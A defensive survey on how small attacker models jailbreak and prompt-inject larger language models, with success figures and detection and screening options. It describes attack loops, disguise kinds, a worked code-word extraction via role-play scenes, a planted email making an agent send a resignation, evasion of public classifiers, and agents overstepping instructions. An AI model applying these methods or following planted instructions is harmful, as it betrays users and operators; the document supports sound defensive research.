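# Detecting small attacker models that generate and adapt adversarial prompts against a larger language model

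## How a small attacker model works

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. An attacker model is another language model, usually much smaller, that writes prompts meant to get past those refusals. The target is the model under attack, or the application built on it. An adversarial prompt is any input intended to make the target break its rules. It is a jailbreak if it comes from the user and seeks something the target should refuse. It is a prompt injection if it is placed in content the target reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect the target from its user's task.

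People found the early jailbreaks by hand, and many people still work this way. An attacker model automates the process by writing a prompt, reading the response and trying again. It needs only black-box access, meaning it can send prompts and read responses, as any customer can, without seeing the target's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

Developers run the same loop against their own systems, which they call red teaming. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a security team that used an attacker model to write each next message and a judge to decide whether the attack had reached its goal, with a limit of 20 turns. A defender who finds such traffic should probably first check whether a colleague is running a test.

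### The loop from the defender's side

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks that run over several turns, describes the general form of the attack loop. The attacker starts with a goal and a limited number of turns. It sends a prompt, and usually the target refuses or a filter blocks the prompt. A judge, which can be a model or a simple rule, then scores the response by how close it came to the goal. The attacker model uses its prompt, the response and the score to write a reworded or disguised version of an earlier attempt at the same goal. The attack succeeds at the first turn whose score reaches a set threshold, and fails if the turns run out first. An attacker can also run several lines of attempts in parallel. With K lines of at most N attempts each, the target receives at most K × N requests for one goal.

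The defender can see prompts, responses, times and account names in the log. The attacker's goal, scores and remaining budget stay on the attacker's machine, so the defender has to infer them.

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) built an early version of the loop, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. Its attacker model keeps the whole history of attempts, but the target gets each prompt in a fresh conversation. This matters for detection because one continuous attack can look to the operator like dozens of unrelated first messages.

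The judge's mistakes also affect the log. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 100 prompt-response pairs. Llama Guard, the safety classifier they chose, wrongly counted 7% of failed attempts as successes and missed 47% of real successes. An attacker using that judge will often continue after it has succeeded, so a long run of further attempts doesn't prove that the target resisted. If the attempts stop suddenly, the attacker may have succeeded, mistaken a failure for a success, or used up its budget.

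An attacker can also learn from refusals. In *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat each turn as a separate attempt, which the attacker revises after reading the last response. They argue that a defence which blocks each query on its own leaks hints about the boundary between allowed and blocked queries, and fails to detect the series of attempts. Such a defence uses stateless detection, which judges each prompt alone, whereas stateful detection judges it together with earlier prompts.

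The attack determines how far back and how widely a stateful detector must look. The *SoK* survey distinguishes what a monitor can see in one turn, in a whole session, and across sessions it has linked. If the attacker splits a goal across isolated sessions and combines the answers elsewhere, no single session contains the harmful intent. Li and colleagues base their argument about that case on the structure of the attacks; their experiments cover only attacks that follow a single line of conversation.

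### Searching afresh and training beforehand

PAIR's attacker is an ordinary language model that works from instructions, with no special training. It starts a new search for each goal and queries the target at every step. Chao and colleagues limited each search to 90 requests, split into 30 parallel lines of up to three attempts each. PAIR broke six of the seven targets, with successful attacks taking an average of 10 to 56 requests depending on the target, but it never succeeded against Claude 2. Attacks were most likely to succeed on the first or second attempt in a line, with diminishing returns after that. Defenders are therefore more likely to see many different opening prompts, each followed by a few revisions, than one long exchange with the target.

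*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which generates several variants of a prompt at each step and drops the unpromising ones before sending the rest to the target. Against GPT-4, TAP reached 90% of its goals with an average of 28.8 requests per goal, while PAIR reached 60% with 37.7. Without pruning, TAP needed nearly twice as many requests. The target's operator therefore sees only the remaining prompts, which probably exclude many of the clumsiest attempts.

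The alternative is to do the search in advance, while training the attacker. In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a short, readable addition to any harmful request. Once trained, it needed one or two seconds per prompt, where earlier optimisation methods took 20 minutes or more. On one target, Vicuna-7B, the first attempt succeeded for 33.4% of requests outside the training data, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded for 87.5%. These figures are called ASR@1 and ASR@10, where ASR@k (attack success rate) is the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

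Those figures come from a crude judge that searched each response for refusal phrases, and a stricter judge lowered the rates by 10 to 15%. If every attempt had independently had the same one-in-three chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded about 98% of the time. Even with the crude judge, the measured rate was lower, which suggests that some goals resisted nearly every variant. Such goals will produce the longest series of attempts in a log.

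AdvPrompter, now dated, writes its prompts from the request alone, without using the target's refusals. An attacker can therefore send its ten prompts together and in any order, whereas PAIR bases each revision on the previous response. The ten prompts in a log share much of their text because each keeps the original request and changes only the ending. In the version presented at ICML 2025, Paulus and colleagues describe retraining target models on such prompts as a promising way to harden them.

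Training an attacker model beforehand on other models also hides most of its traffic from the target's defender. Paulus and colleagues trained against open models and then sent the resulting prompts to closed ones, with some success. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports a similar result for prompt injection. A 4-billion-parameter attacker trained against GPT-5.6-Terra had some success on all six targets that were not used in its training.

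If an attacker model were trained against an operator's systems, the operator would almost certainly notice the volume of prompts. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker three times, and each run produced 36,864 prompts.

Tava's experiment measured how similar an attacker's prompts become during training. The attacker had 14 billion parameters, and the target was a smaller model that learned to refuse as the attack went on. After each round, Tava took eight prompts for the same goal and measured how far apart they lay in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings are close together. By the end of training, this spread had shrunk by 37 to 39%, though part of the drop reflects longer prompts, and among prompts of similar length it was nearer 30%. The share of near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5% to between 13 and 21%, and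 success at the first attempt rose from almost nothing to between 58 and 81%. In two of the three runs, the spread first grew well beyond its starting value, so a partly trained attacker's prompts can be more varied than an untrained one's.

A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), examined why the attacker's prompts become less varied. Prompts closest to an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those closest to an earlier failure. Prompts with the most common four-word opening worked 5 to 16 points more often than the rest. Training that rewards only success therefore pushes the attacker towards both kinds of prompt. Midway through training, an attacker facing a fixed target had lost half the original spread of its prompts, while one facing a regularly updated target still had 89% of it. Each condition was run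 only once, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the direction of the difference makes sense.

A trained attacker may need only one or a few requests per goal, which makes it hard to detect by counting requests. But patterns in its prompts, including the openings it uses most, may recur across goals and accounts, and a defender can look for these. Although Tava's prompts became more alike, most still fell outside the near-duplicate cut-off at the end, so a detector that matched only almost identical text would have missed them.

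Some attacks have started to combine searching with training. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) updates the attacker's weights during the attack. The attacker sends a group of prompts, receives a score for each response, and has its weights updated before it sends the next group. The log of such an attack should show bursts of attempts at one goal, with the prompts gradually becoming more like those that have worked so far.

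### Why use a small model

Small attacker models are cheap to sample, which matters because the loop discards most of its output. Even with Mixtral, a mid-sized attacker, Chao and colleagues' successful PAIR attacks on Vicuna took an average of 34 seconds and cost less than three cents each. The attacker does not have to be small, though. The security team in the LLMON paper used DeepSeek-V3.2, a very large model.

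A small model also runs on the attacker's own hardware, so no provider can read the prompts as the model writes them or close the attacker's account. Only the operator of the target model can notice the attack.

Commercial models often refuse to write jailbreaks, and when they do comply, the result may be weak. When Chao and colleagues compared attacker models, GPT-3.5 did worst, succeeding on 69% of goals, while the far smaller Vicuna-13B succeeded on 78%. They suspect GPT-3.5's safety training was the cause, but also mention that it had more trouble with the required output format. Someone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse, or start from a version that was never trained to refuse, as Paulus and colleagues did. In Tava's first experiment, a check for prompts that were too short, too long or themselves refusals rejected at most 2.9% of what the attacker wrote after training.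 A small model is less skilled, however, and how much this matters depends on the target.

### Kinds of disguise

Variants differ in how they hide the request. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, a survey of attacks and defences, describe a long list of techniques, most of which come down to a few kinds:

- Rewording puts the same request in other words or another sentence structure, so that it no longer matches known wording.
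- Role-play framing places the request inside a story, a hypothetical case or the lines of a character.
- Encoding turns the text into a form that the target can decode and a simple filter cannot read.
- Unusual characters, including deliberate misspellings, break up the words that a filter searches for.
- Splitting over turns divides the request into parts that each look harmless.

Attackers combine these techniques freely, but use some more often than others. Tava labelled each successful prompt with the nearest of seven short descriptions, and late in training 63% of 5,616 successes fell under fiction and hypothetical cases. The label for encoding, misspelling and splitting accounted for 0.1%. A detector that looked only for strange text would have caught almost none of the successes. But Tava's target had no filter in front of it, so the attacker had nothing to gain from text that a filter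 cannot read. The mix could well change if the target had a keyword filter.

### Eight attempts at a code word

Suppose an operator gives a target model one rule, to keep a code word secret, and someone runs a searching attacker model against it. The attacker sends eight requests within two minutes, each in a new conversation. The attacker's judge assigns the scores, out of ten, and the operator never sees them.

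| Attempt | What the prompt does | Response | Score | What repeats | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks outright for the code word | Refusal | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | Asks again, more politely | Refusal | 1 | The request and most of the words | Tone |
| 3 | Puts the question into a short scene between two characters | Refusal that confirms a code word exists | 3 | The request | The frame |
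| 4 | Uses the scene again with other characters | Refusal that describes the rule | 4 | Opening words, scene, request | Names and small details |
| 5 | Asks in encoded text, without the scene | Blocked by a filter | 0 | The goal only | Everything on the surface |
| 6 | Returns to the scene and asks for a detail about the word | Gives the detail | 6 | Opening words, scene | What it asks for |
| 7 | Asks for a second detail in the same scene | Gives the detail | 8 | Nearly the whole text | One phrase |
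| 8 | Offers a guess in the same scene and asks for confirmation | Confirms the word | 10 | Opening words, scene | The final question |

Attempt 5 uses encoding and is blocked by input screening, which checks a prompt, or content about to enter the context, before the target processes it. This single block is enough to make the attacker return to plain language in attempt 6. An attacker that changes its prompts in response to the defence, including the detector, is called an adaptive attacker. After attempt 8, the score reaches the threshold and the requests stop.

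A prompt classifier, a model trained to score prompts as adversarial or harmless, would have a fair chance of catching attempt 1 on its own. It could easily let through attempts 6 and 7, which extracted the secret, because each looks like part of a word puzzle. The attack is much easier to see when the prompts are compared, since all eight pursue the same word and five share a scene and an opening. Attempt 5 is harder to link to the others because it has no words in common with them until someone decodes it.

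For the same goal, an attacker like AdvPrompter would have sent eight prompts within seconds, all with the same request and a new ending, and none showing any sign of adapting to a refusal. Its log would have been easier to tell from a person's than the searching attacker's log. A bored customer who treats the code word as a guessing game could leave much the same log as the searching attacker, though more slowly. Cases like this raise a detector's false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts or accounts that it flags.

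## Judging how dangerous a small attacker is to a larger target

How much effort a defender should put into detecting a small attacker model depends partly on how often it succeeds. At least some small models trained to attack can do serious harm to a larger target. Small models that work only from instructions usually can't do much harm, because talking a target into breaking its rules takes skill that larger models generally have more of, and a more capable target should be better at working out what a prompt is for.

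### Attackers that work from instructions

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attacker models with 29 target models. The attackers were open models, the weakest of which had 1 billion parameters, and the targets also included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training, so that refusals would not make an attacker look unskilled. Each attacker then used four published methods, including PAIR and TAP, to pursue 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. A separate judge, which gave the attacker no feedback, scored every response afterwards. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method, so their figures lean towards the worst case.

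The paper measures capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. An attacker's average success across the targets rose almost linearly with its exam score. The paper reports a rank correlation above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another, both of which are strong. The best attacker scored about 0.62 on the exam. As targets' scores approached that level, the highest success rate that any attacker reached against them declined gradually, then dropped quickly once targets scored above it.

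To model this, Panfilov and colleagues convert each score p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores close to 0 or 1. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's, and the model is a straight line:

logit(attack success rate) = k × gap + b

In ordinary percentages, the line becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The researchers fitted a separate line for each target, and the median line had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, an attacker succeeds 31% of the time against a target with the same score. An attacker that scores 0.8 succeeds 91% of the time against a target that scores 0.4. If the scores are swapped, the rate is 2%. The true rate could be higher than 2%, since for the widest gaps in the study the researchers report only that success did not exceed 20%.

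The curve also differs between targets. Llama 3 targets were harder to break than expected from their exam scores, and four early Llama models resisted far more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues suspect this resistance came from the four models' safety training; some of them also refused harmless requests. New attack methods can also shift the curve. TAP kept working over wider gaps than the other three methods. The gap for any deployed target shrinks over time, because its score stays fixed while open models keep improving.

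Other studies of instructed attackers mostly agree on the direction, but the relationship looks weaker. *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.51 between the harmfulness of responses and the logarithm of the attacker-to-target size ratio, so size explains only about a quarter of the variation. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), the best of eight attackers was one of the smallest, Phi-3.5-mini. It succeeded in 13.0% of attempts against a 70-billion-parameter target, compared with 7.3% for a 72-billion-parameter attacker, although the task tested faithfulness rather than harmful requests. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) gave the same elaborate instructions to attackers of 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the smallest still averaged 65% success, compared with 76% for the 8-billion-parameter attacker.

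A more capable attacker sometimes has no advantage over a weaker one. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes attackers that tried to persuade targets to write one-sided essays against the scientific consensus. On two topics (Holocaust denial, and race and IQ), even Claude Opus failed as the attacker within five turns. A target that refuses firmly enough on a topic may therefore be safe from both strong and weak attackers, at least over a short conversation.

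### What training changes

The main opposing evidence comes from *Climbing the Hill*, in which Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker to write prompt injections. The targets were agents, models that act through tools such as a code repository or an online shop. The attacker had ten attempts at each of 560 test cases, and an attempt succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

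The attacker reached an ASR@10 of 93.8% against GPT-5.6-Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6-Terra, a more robust model from the same family. Attackers trained with two earlier methods scored 0% against both. These figures include cases from the GitHub part of the benchmark, which the attacker trained on. Against Terra, ASR@10 was 58.3% on the GitHub tasks, 45.0% on daily-life tasks and 31.7% on shopping. It was 29.9% on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, which was not used in training. The attacker therefore did best on the kind of task it had trained on, but kept more than half of that success rate on the others.

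Yin and colleagues also tested the same 4-billion-parameter model without any attack training. It scored 0% against every target they tried except Muse-Spark-1.2, where its ASR@10 was 0.2%. This is probably the most useful comparison for a defender, because the two versions of the model differed only in training.

The attacker built for Terra reached an ASR@10 ranging from 21.8% (Gemini-3.6-flash) to 95.4% (DeepSeek-v4-flash) on the six models it had never trained on. It succeeded in 87.1% of cases against one of the six, a version of Qwen that its developers had hardened specifically against adaptive prompt injection. Raising Terra's reasoning effort from low to high reduced the attacker's success rate against it only from 48.4% to 43.6%.

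GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the family, did much better, with an ASR@10 of 7.3%. But Yin and colleagues could not afford to train an attacker against Sol, so this figure comes from an attacker built for a different model. Against Muse-Spark-1.2, the attacker built for Terra reached 35.5%, and after further training against that target it reached 82.3%. The further-trained attacker scored 73.9% against Muse-Spark-1.3, a newer version that Meta had reported was more resistant to prompt injection. An operator who tests a target with an attacker trained against another model should expect one trained against the target itself to do better, possibly by a lot.

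Similar evidence exists for jailbreaks, though the measurements are less solid. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter attackers and tested them on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model whose provider also runs a content classifier. With 128 attempts per request, an attacker trained against GLM succeeded on 85.0% of requests, and one trained against a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on 92.5%. Before training, the same attacker model succeeded on 27.5%.

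Automated judges produced those rates. When one of the researchers checked responses by hand, the team found that such judges can overstate success by up to 213%, which would turn a true rate of 20% into a reported 63%. Success against GLM was still high after the team corrected for this error. Attacks transferred less well when the model used in training and the target differed a lot in robustness.

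Even smaller attackers have worked against older targets. In *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) transferred attack skill into a model of about 110 million parameters. With up to 100 attempts per request, it broke GPT-4 on 96.4% of requests when success was measured by searching for refusal phrases, but on 69.2% when a model judged the responses.

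### Why both results can hold

The capability-gap curve describes general-purpose models instructed to attack. In Panfilov and colleagues' data, attack success tracked scores on the social-science parts of the exam, such as psychology, more closely than scores on the science and engineering parts. They speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion and psychological insight. A small general-purpose model has less of both. Yin and colleagues' untrained attacker rarely succeeded against frontier models, which is broadly consistent with the curve.

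Exam scores stop being a reliable guide to attack skill once a model has been trained to attack. The 4-billion-parameter model presumably knew no more psychology after its training than before, yet its success rate against Terra rose from zero to 45.0%. Panfilov and colleagues anticipated this problem in their study's limitations, noting that an exam score would not reflect the change if someone trained a weak model into a strong attacker. They found some reassurance in earlier findings that trained attackers often transfer poorly to newer targets. For prompt injection, the results in *Climbing the Hill* have removed much of that reassurance.

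The tasks also differ. In a jailbreak, the request itself is a warning sign. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the planted task might be to open an issue in a code repository, an ordinary thing for an agent to do. To resist, the target has to notice that the instruction came from the content it was reading, not from its user. A high exam score may not help much with that. We therefore can't use the 45.0% to estimate how often a small attacker would jailbreak Terra, or the curve's 2% to estimate the risk of injection.

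The evidence on small jailbreak attackers is weaker for the most capable target models. Rahman and colleagues report a 61% success rate against GPT-5.5 on one set of harmful goals, but the only protection they added was a written safety prompt, and they counted successes using the same judge that had guided the attacker.

An attacker model's size is a poor guide to its danger unless the defender also knows whether someone has trained it to attack, which the defender usually won't. It seems sensible to use the capability gap to estimate what a casual attacker can do with an off-the-shelf model, and to assume that a determined attacker can do considerably better.

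### What repeated attempts add

The attacker's ASR@1 against Terra was 18.3%. Ten independent attempts at that rate would have broken about 87% of the cases (1 − 0.817^10), but the measured share was 45.0%. The same calculation also overestimates AdvPrompter's results and those for every target below. All of these targets faced the attacker trained against Terra.

| Target | ASR@1 | ASR@10 if attempts were independent | Measured ASR@10 |
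|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.6% | over 99.9% | 93.8% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 91% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3% | 87% | 45.0% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 78% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 55% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 49% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9% | 25% | 7.3% |

This is because successes cluster on the easier cases. Against Terra, all ten prompts failed in 55% of cases. In the other 45%, an average of about four of the ten prompts succeeded (18.3 / 45.0 = 0.41).

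This weakens the case for relying on attempt limits. The attacker often succeeds early against targets it can beat, and the other targets would probably have held without a limit. Sol is the only target for which Yin and colleagues report a figure between one and ten attempts. The attacker's success rate against it was 2.9% after one attempt, 5.7% after five and 7.3% after ten. Cutting the limit from ten attempts to five would have prevented only about a fifth of the successes. A limit of one would have prevented about 60%, but no operator can hold ordinary users to one request.

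Those ten prompts were written without feedback, however. A limit on requests should be more effective against an attacker that reads each response before writing the next prompt. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes OpenAI's internal red-teaming model, compares an attacker that could test prompts on the target and see the results with one that generated many prompts and kept the best. With the same number of calls to the target, the attacker with feedback succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of calls. *SIRAJ* (2025) reports that a trained attacker's success against GPT-5 kept rising with additional rounds, even though its training had used only three. A limit of ten requests per goal would also have stopped many of PAIR's attacks.

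A limit on attempts per account would miss most of what an attacker does if it plants ten injections in ten different documents, or rehearses on another model and sends only what worked there. The operator also can't rely on an attacker failing to recognize its own successes. When Panfilov and colleagues gave two attackers better or worse judges, ASR@25 hardly changed. The worse judges only made it harder to pick out the best prompt afterwards, when the target had already produced the harmful response.

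Clustering means that a few kinds of task may account for much of the risk. On AgentDojo, the attacker trained against Terra reached an ASR@10 of 91.4% on tasks involving Slack, but only 17.7% on those in a general office workspace. An average over the whole benchmark would have been of little use to the operator of a Slack assistant. Operators should measure attack success on their own tasks, then start by screening or restricting those where attacks repeatedly succeed.

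### Evidence from real traffic

All of these success rates come from research tests. No public report of a fine-tuned attacker model in real traffic has turned up. Someone may still be using one, because it would be hard to prove from a prompt's text alone that a small trained model wrote it.

The closest field data are on prompt injections on the public web. Google searched for known injection patterns, and SecurityWeek reports that its researchers considered the attempts they found relatively unsophisticated. Google's count of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains, which they took as a sign of organised tooling, but neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

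Shared templates suggest copying more than a trained attacker, which writes new text for each case. But a search for known patterns is a poor way to find new text, and a sweep of the public web leaves out emails, private documents and chat sessions. These findings are good evidence that crude injection is common enough to worry about, but weak evidence for or against the use of trained attackers.

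In the one report of a live provider reacting to this kind of work, OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues' account during their preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for red-teaming access. They don't explain what triggered the suspension, so it could have been the wording of the prompts, their volume or something else. They then switched to GLM, whose provider blocked some of their requests, but they still measured high success rates. They have also released their trained attacker models, so others can use them without training their own.

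## Deciding what to detect and why to screen before the target

An operator who wants to detect an attacker model could look for an adversarial prompt, a program that sends prompts, or a series of prompts that amounts to a search. Each can occur without the other two. For example, a person can type a jailbreak by hand, and a company's nightly test script can send prompts that aren't adversarial. In the code-word example, the series was stronger evidence than any single prompt.

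### Three questions about the traffic

To decide whether a prompt is adversarial, a detector needs the prompt's text, the conversation around it and the rules the target must follow. It doesn't need to identify the author, since a jailbreak copied from a forum can do as much harm as one written by a trained model.

Evidence that the sender is a program comes mostly from outside the text. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, recorded 720 web visits by twelve people, six simple bots and three agents built on language models, all doing shopping tasks. Four classifiers using 40 features that a website can observe sorted the visits with an average accuracy of 95.8%. Older detectors that classify visitors only as "human" or "bot" do worse with agents. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that three such detectors missed between 30.0% and 39.1% of agents, and that adding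 a third category for agents closed the gap. Agents could be identified by the way automation software operates a browser, even when they replayed real people's cursor movements. An attacker model that calls an API directly doesn't use a browser, so it leaves none of these traces.

Timing can still be observed at an API. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, used posting rhythm to separate what agents posted on their own from what people had prompted them to post. Promotional wording and other cues in the text had almost no relation to the timing-based classification. Because the text was judged only against timing, the study doesn't prove that the text was uninformative, but it is a reason not to infer the sender from style.

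Some researchers try to identify the program itself. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy network services that make an intruding agent write something, such as a change record, before it receives credentials. They picked the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time by combining what agents declared about themselves with how they wrote and behaved. The method compares an intruder with samples from known models, so it would have no samples from a privately trained attacker. It also needs the decoys, so it is more useful against network intrusions than for an ordinary chat service.

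An automated sender is not necessarily malicious. Web services increasingly accept agents as customers, and at an API nearly every caller is a program. Some agents sign their requests, and the service checks the signature against a registered public key, but this proves only who operates the agent. Xu and Li also tested a challenge meant to admit agents but block simple scripts, in which the client answers a question about a long passage. Eight language models got 96.5% of the answers right. An attacker model would presumably pass too, since it is a language model.

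Automation is therefore supporting evidence at best. It can help distinguish a searching attacker from the bored customer in the code-word example. It can mislead in cases of prompt injection, because the account whose session contains the injection usually belongs to the victim.

A search shows up as a repeated goal, reused text and revisions that follow refusals. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), six red-teamers produced more than 100,000 attacks over two months, using 1,159 user IDs. The monitor was built to catch harmful tasks split across accounts. To the researchers' surprise, it also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because the red-teamers reused variants across sessions even after switching IDs.

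A developer who tries thirty wordings of a product description is also running a search. A search matters to the defender only if it aims at something the target should refuse, so a search detector still needs some judgement about the prompts. It seems sensible to start by detecting adversarial prompts, then add search detection, and use signs of automation to decide unclear cases.

### Five places to check

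Chen and colleagues group defences by whether they work on the input, the generation of the answer or the model's parameters. In agents, a check can also run just before a tool action.

| Point of control | What it can examine | What it costs | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input screening | The prompt, or content about to enter the context | A classifier run on everything that comes in, and some delay | Before the target reads the text |
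| The target's own refusal | The whole conversation, as far as the target understands it | Training beforehand, and the target's compute for every refusal | After the target has read the prompt |
| Monitoring of activations | The numbers the target computes internally as it processes text | Very little per request, but it requires access to the model's internals | While the target reads or answers |
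| Output screening | The answer, sometimes together with the prompt | A classifier run on every answer | During or after the answer |
| Checks on tool actions | The proposed action and what the user asked for | A classifier run for each risky action | After the target chooses an action, before it runs |

Activation monitoring adds little computation because it reuses activations the target has already computed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's use of a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, their probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned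 from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. An operator who rents the target through an API usually can't read its activations, so only the provider can use such a probe.

A probe can raise an alarm partway through an answer, but some activation monitors act later. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that averages its signal over the whole response. A provider can still use the result to review an account, but to block the answer it must delay sending it until the check is done.

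Checks on tool actions run last, but still before the harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for its coding agent. A fast classifier flags anything doubtful, and a slower one then reasons about the flagged actions. On 10,000 real tool calls, the fast stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two together 0.4%. The lower rate came with more misses. The two stages together missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. These tests are weak evidence of how the check would perform against a trained attacker. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, most of Anthropic's subscription plans now run this check by default.

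### What early screening gains

The main argument for input screening is that a blocked attacker gets no response from the target to learn from. In the code-word example, two of the refusals gave away information, whereas a plain block would have revealed only that the prompt had failed. Attackers that can see results tend to do better than those that can't, so withholding the response should slow the attacker's search.

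Early screening also prevents harmful tool actions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an injection that the company's trained attacker found against its browser agent. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email during the task and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead. An output screen that checked only the agent's final message would have run after the resignation was sent.

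Saving compute is a weak reason to screen prompts before they reach the target. A screen saves the compute the target would have used on blocked prompts, but it also has to run on all the prompts it lets through. It reduces total compute only if the share of traffic it blocks is larger than its own compute as a share of the target's. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute of the company's newest system at about 1%. That system refused 0.05% of production traffic, so it uses roughly twenty times the compute it could save. Screening might save compute while someone is flooding the service with adversarial prompts.

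Operators can also update a screen without retraining the target. When OpenAI's attacker finds a new kind of injection, the company trains the browser agent against it and also uses the attack to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. A separate screen can protect several targets and stay in place when the operator replaces one of them. Operators must retrain a probe for each new target because it reads that model's activations.

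### Screening what an agent reads

A screen for an agent has to check outside content, including tool results, as well as the user's message, before any of it enters the context. A user can ask for a summary of unread emails without writing anything adversarial, but the emails may contain planted instructions. OpenAI also lists attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums and web pages as places where an agent can encounter such instructions.

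Anthropic's coding agent does this with a classifier that scans file contents, fetched pages, command output and external tool responses. If something looks like an injection, the agent still receives it, with a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. A false alarm therefore does less damage than a wrongful block would. This matters because an agent may make dozens of tool calls per task. Even at the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured for its action check, a task with 50 checked calls would have about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors were independent.

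OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that screens of this kind usually miss fully developed attacks. The most effective injections now resemble social engineering, such as a plausible work email that claims the assistant has authority to submit employee data. One attack reported to OpenAI in 2025 worked half the time in testing. To detect such an email, a screen would have to determine whether its claims were true, often without the necessary context. OpenAI gives no miss rates, but its argument fits the results in *Climbing the Hill*, where a planted task could look like ordinary work.

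OpenAI limits what a deceived agent can do. When its assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, a separate check either shows the user what would be sent or blocks the transmission. The input screen is still useful alongside checks on actions. Anthropic keeps tool results away from its action check so that planted text can't mislead both the agent and the check. An injection must then get past the input screen, redirect the agent and produce an action that looks like something the user wanted. The last condition is easiest to meet when the planted task closely resembles the user's own, so operators depend most on the input screen in those cases.

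### What a block reveals

An adaptive attacker still learns from a block that it should try something else, and many blocks together hint at where the boundary between allowed and blocked prompts lies. But the attacker learns less from each block than from a full response, and the operator can limit what it learns further by giving no reason for the block or by sending a misleading reply.

The operator could also flag prompts silently and let the target answer. Aremu and colleagues point out that attackers who never learn whether the monitor flagged them can't use repeated attempts to get better at evading it. But silent flagging gives up the main benefit of early screening, because the attacker receives the target's responses and any tool actions go ahead. It suits cases where a single success does little harm and the operator wants to see what the account does next.

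Hiding the verdict doesn't help if the attacker has a copy of the screen. Many operators use openly available safety classifiers, and an attacker can test prompts against one privately, so the operator never sees the failed attempts. Aremu and colleagues set each monitor to flag 1% of harmless traffic and let attackers practise on their own copies. The attackers evaded every existing monitor in the comparison at least 79% of the time. A new method that depends on a secret key more than halved that rate. Even attacks that weren't designed to evade the monitor got past two public classifiers 39% to 90% of the time, depending on the attack and the classifier.

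The exact rates may not apply to input screens, because these monitors judged responses and the researchers were testing their own method against rivals. Input screens still share the underlying problem that anyone can practise against a fixed public classifier. An operator who uses one should at least fine-tune it privately, and should not treat a lack of blocked prompts in the log as evidence that nobody is attacking.

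### When the target understands more than the screen

A screen is usually smaller than the target because it has to run on every input, so the target may be able to decode a disguised prompt that the screen can't. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this weakness can't, in principle, be removed.

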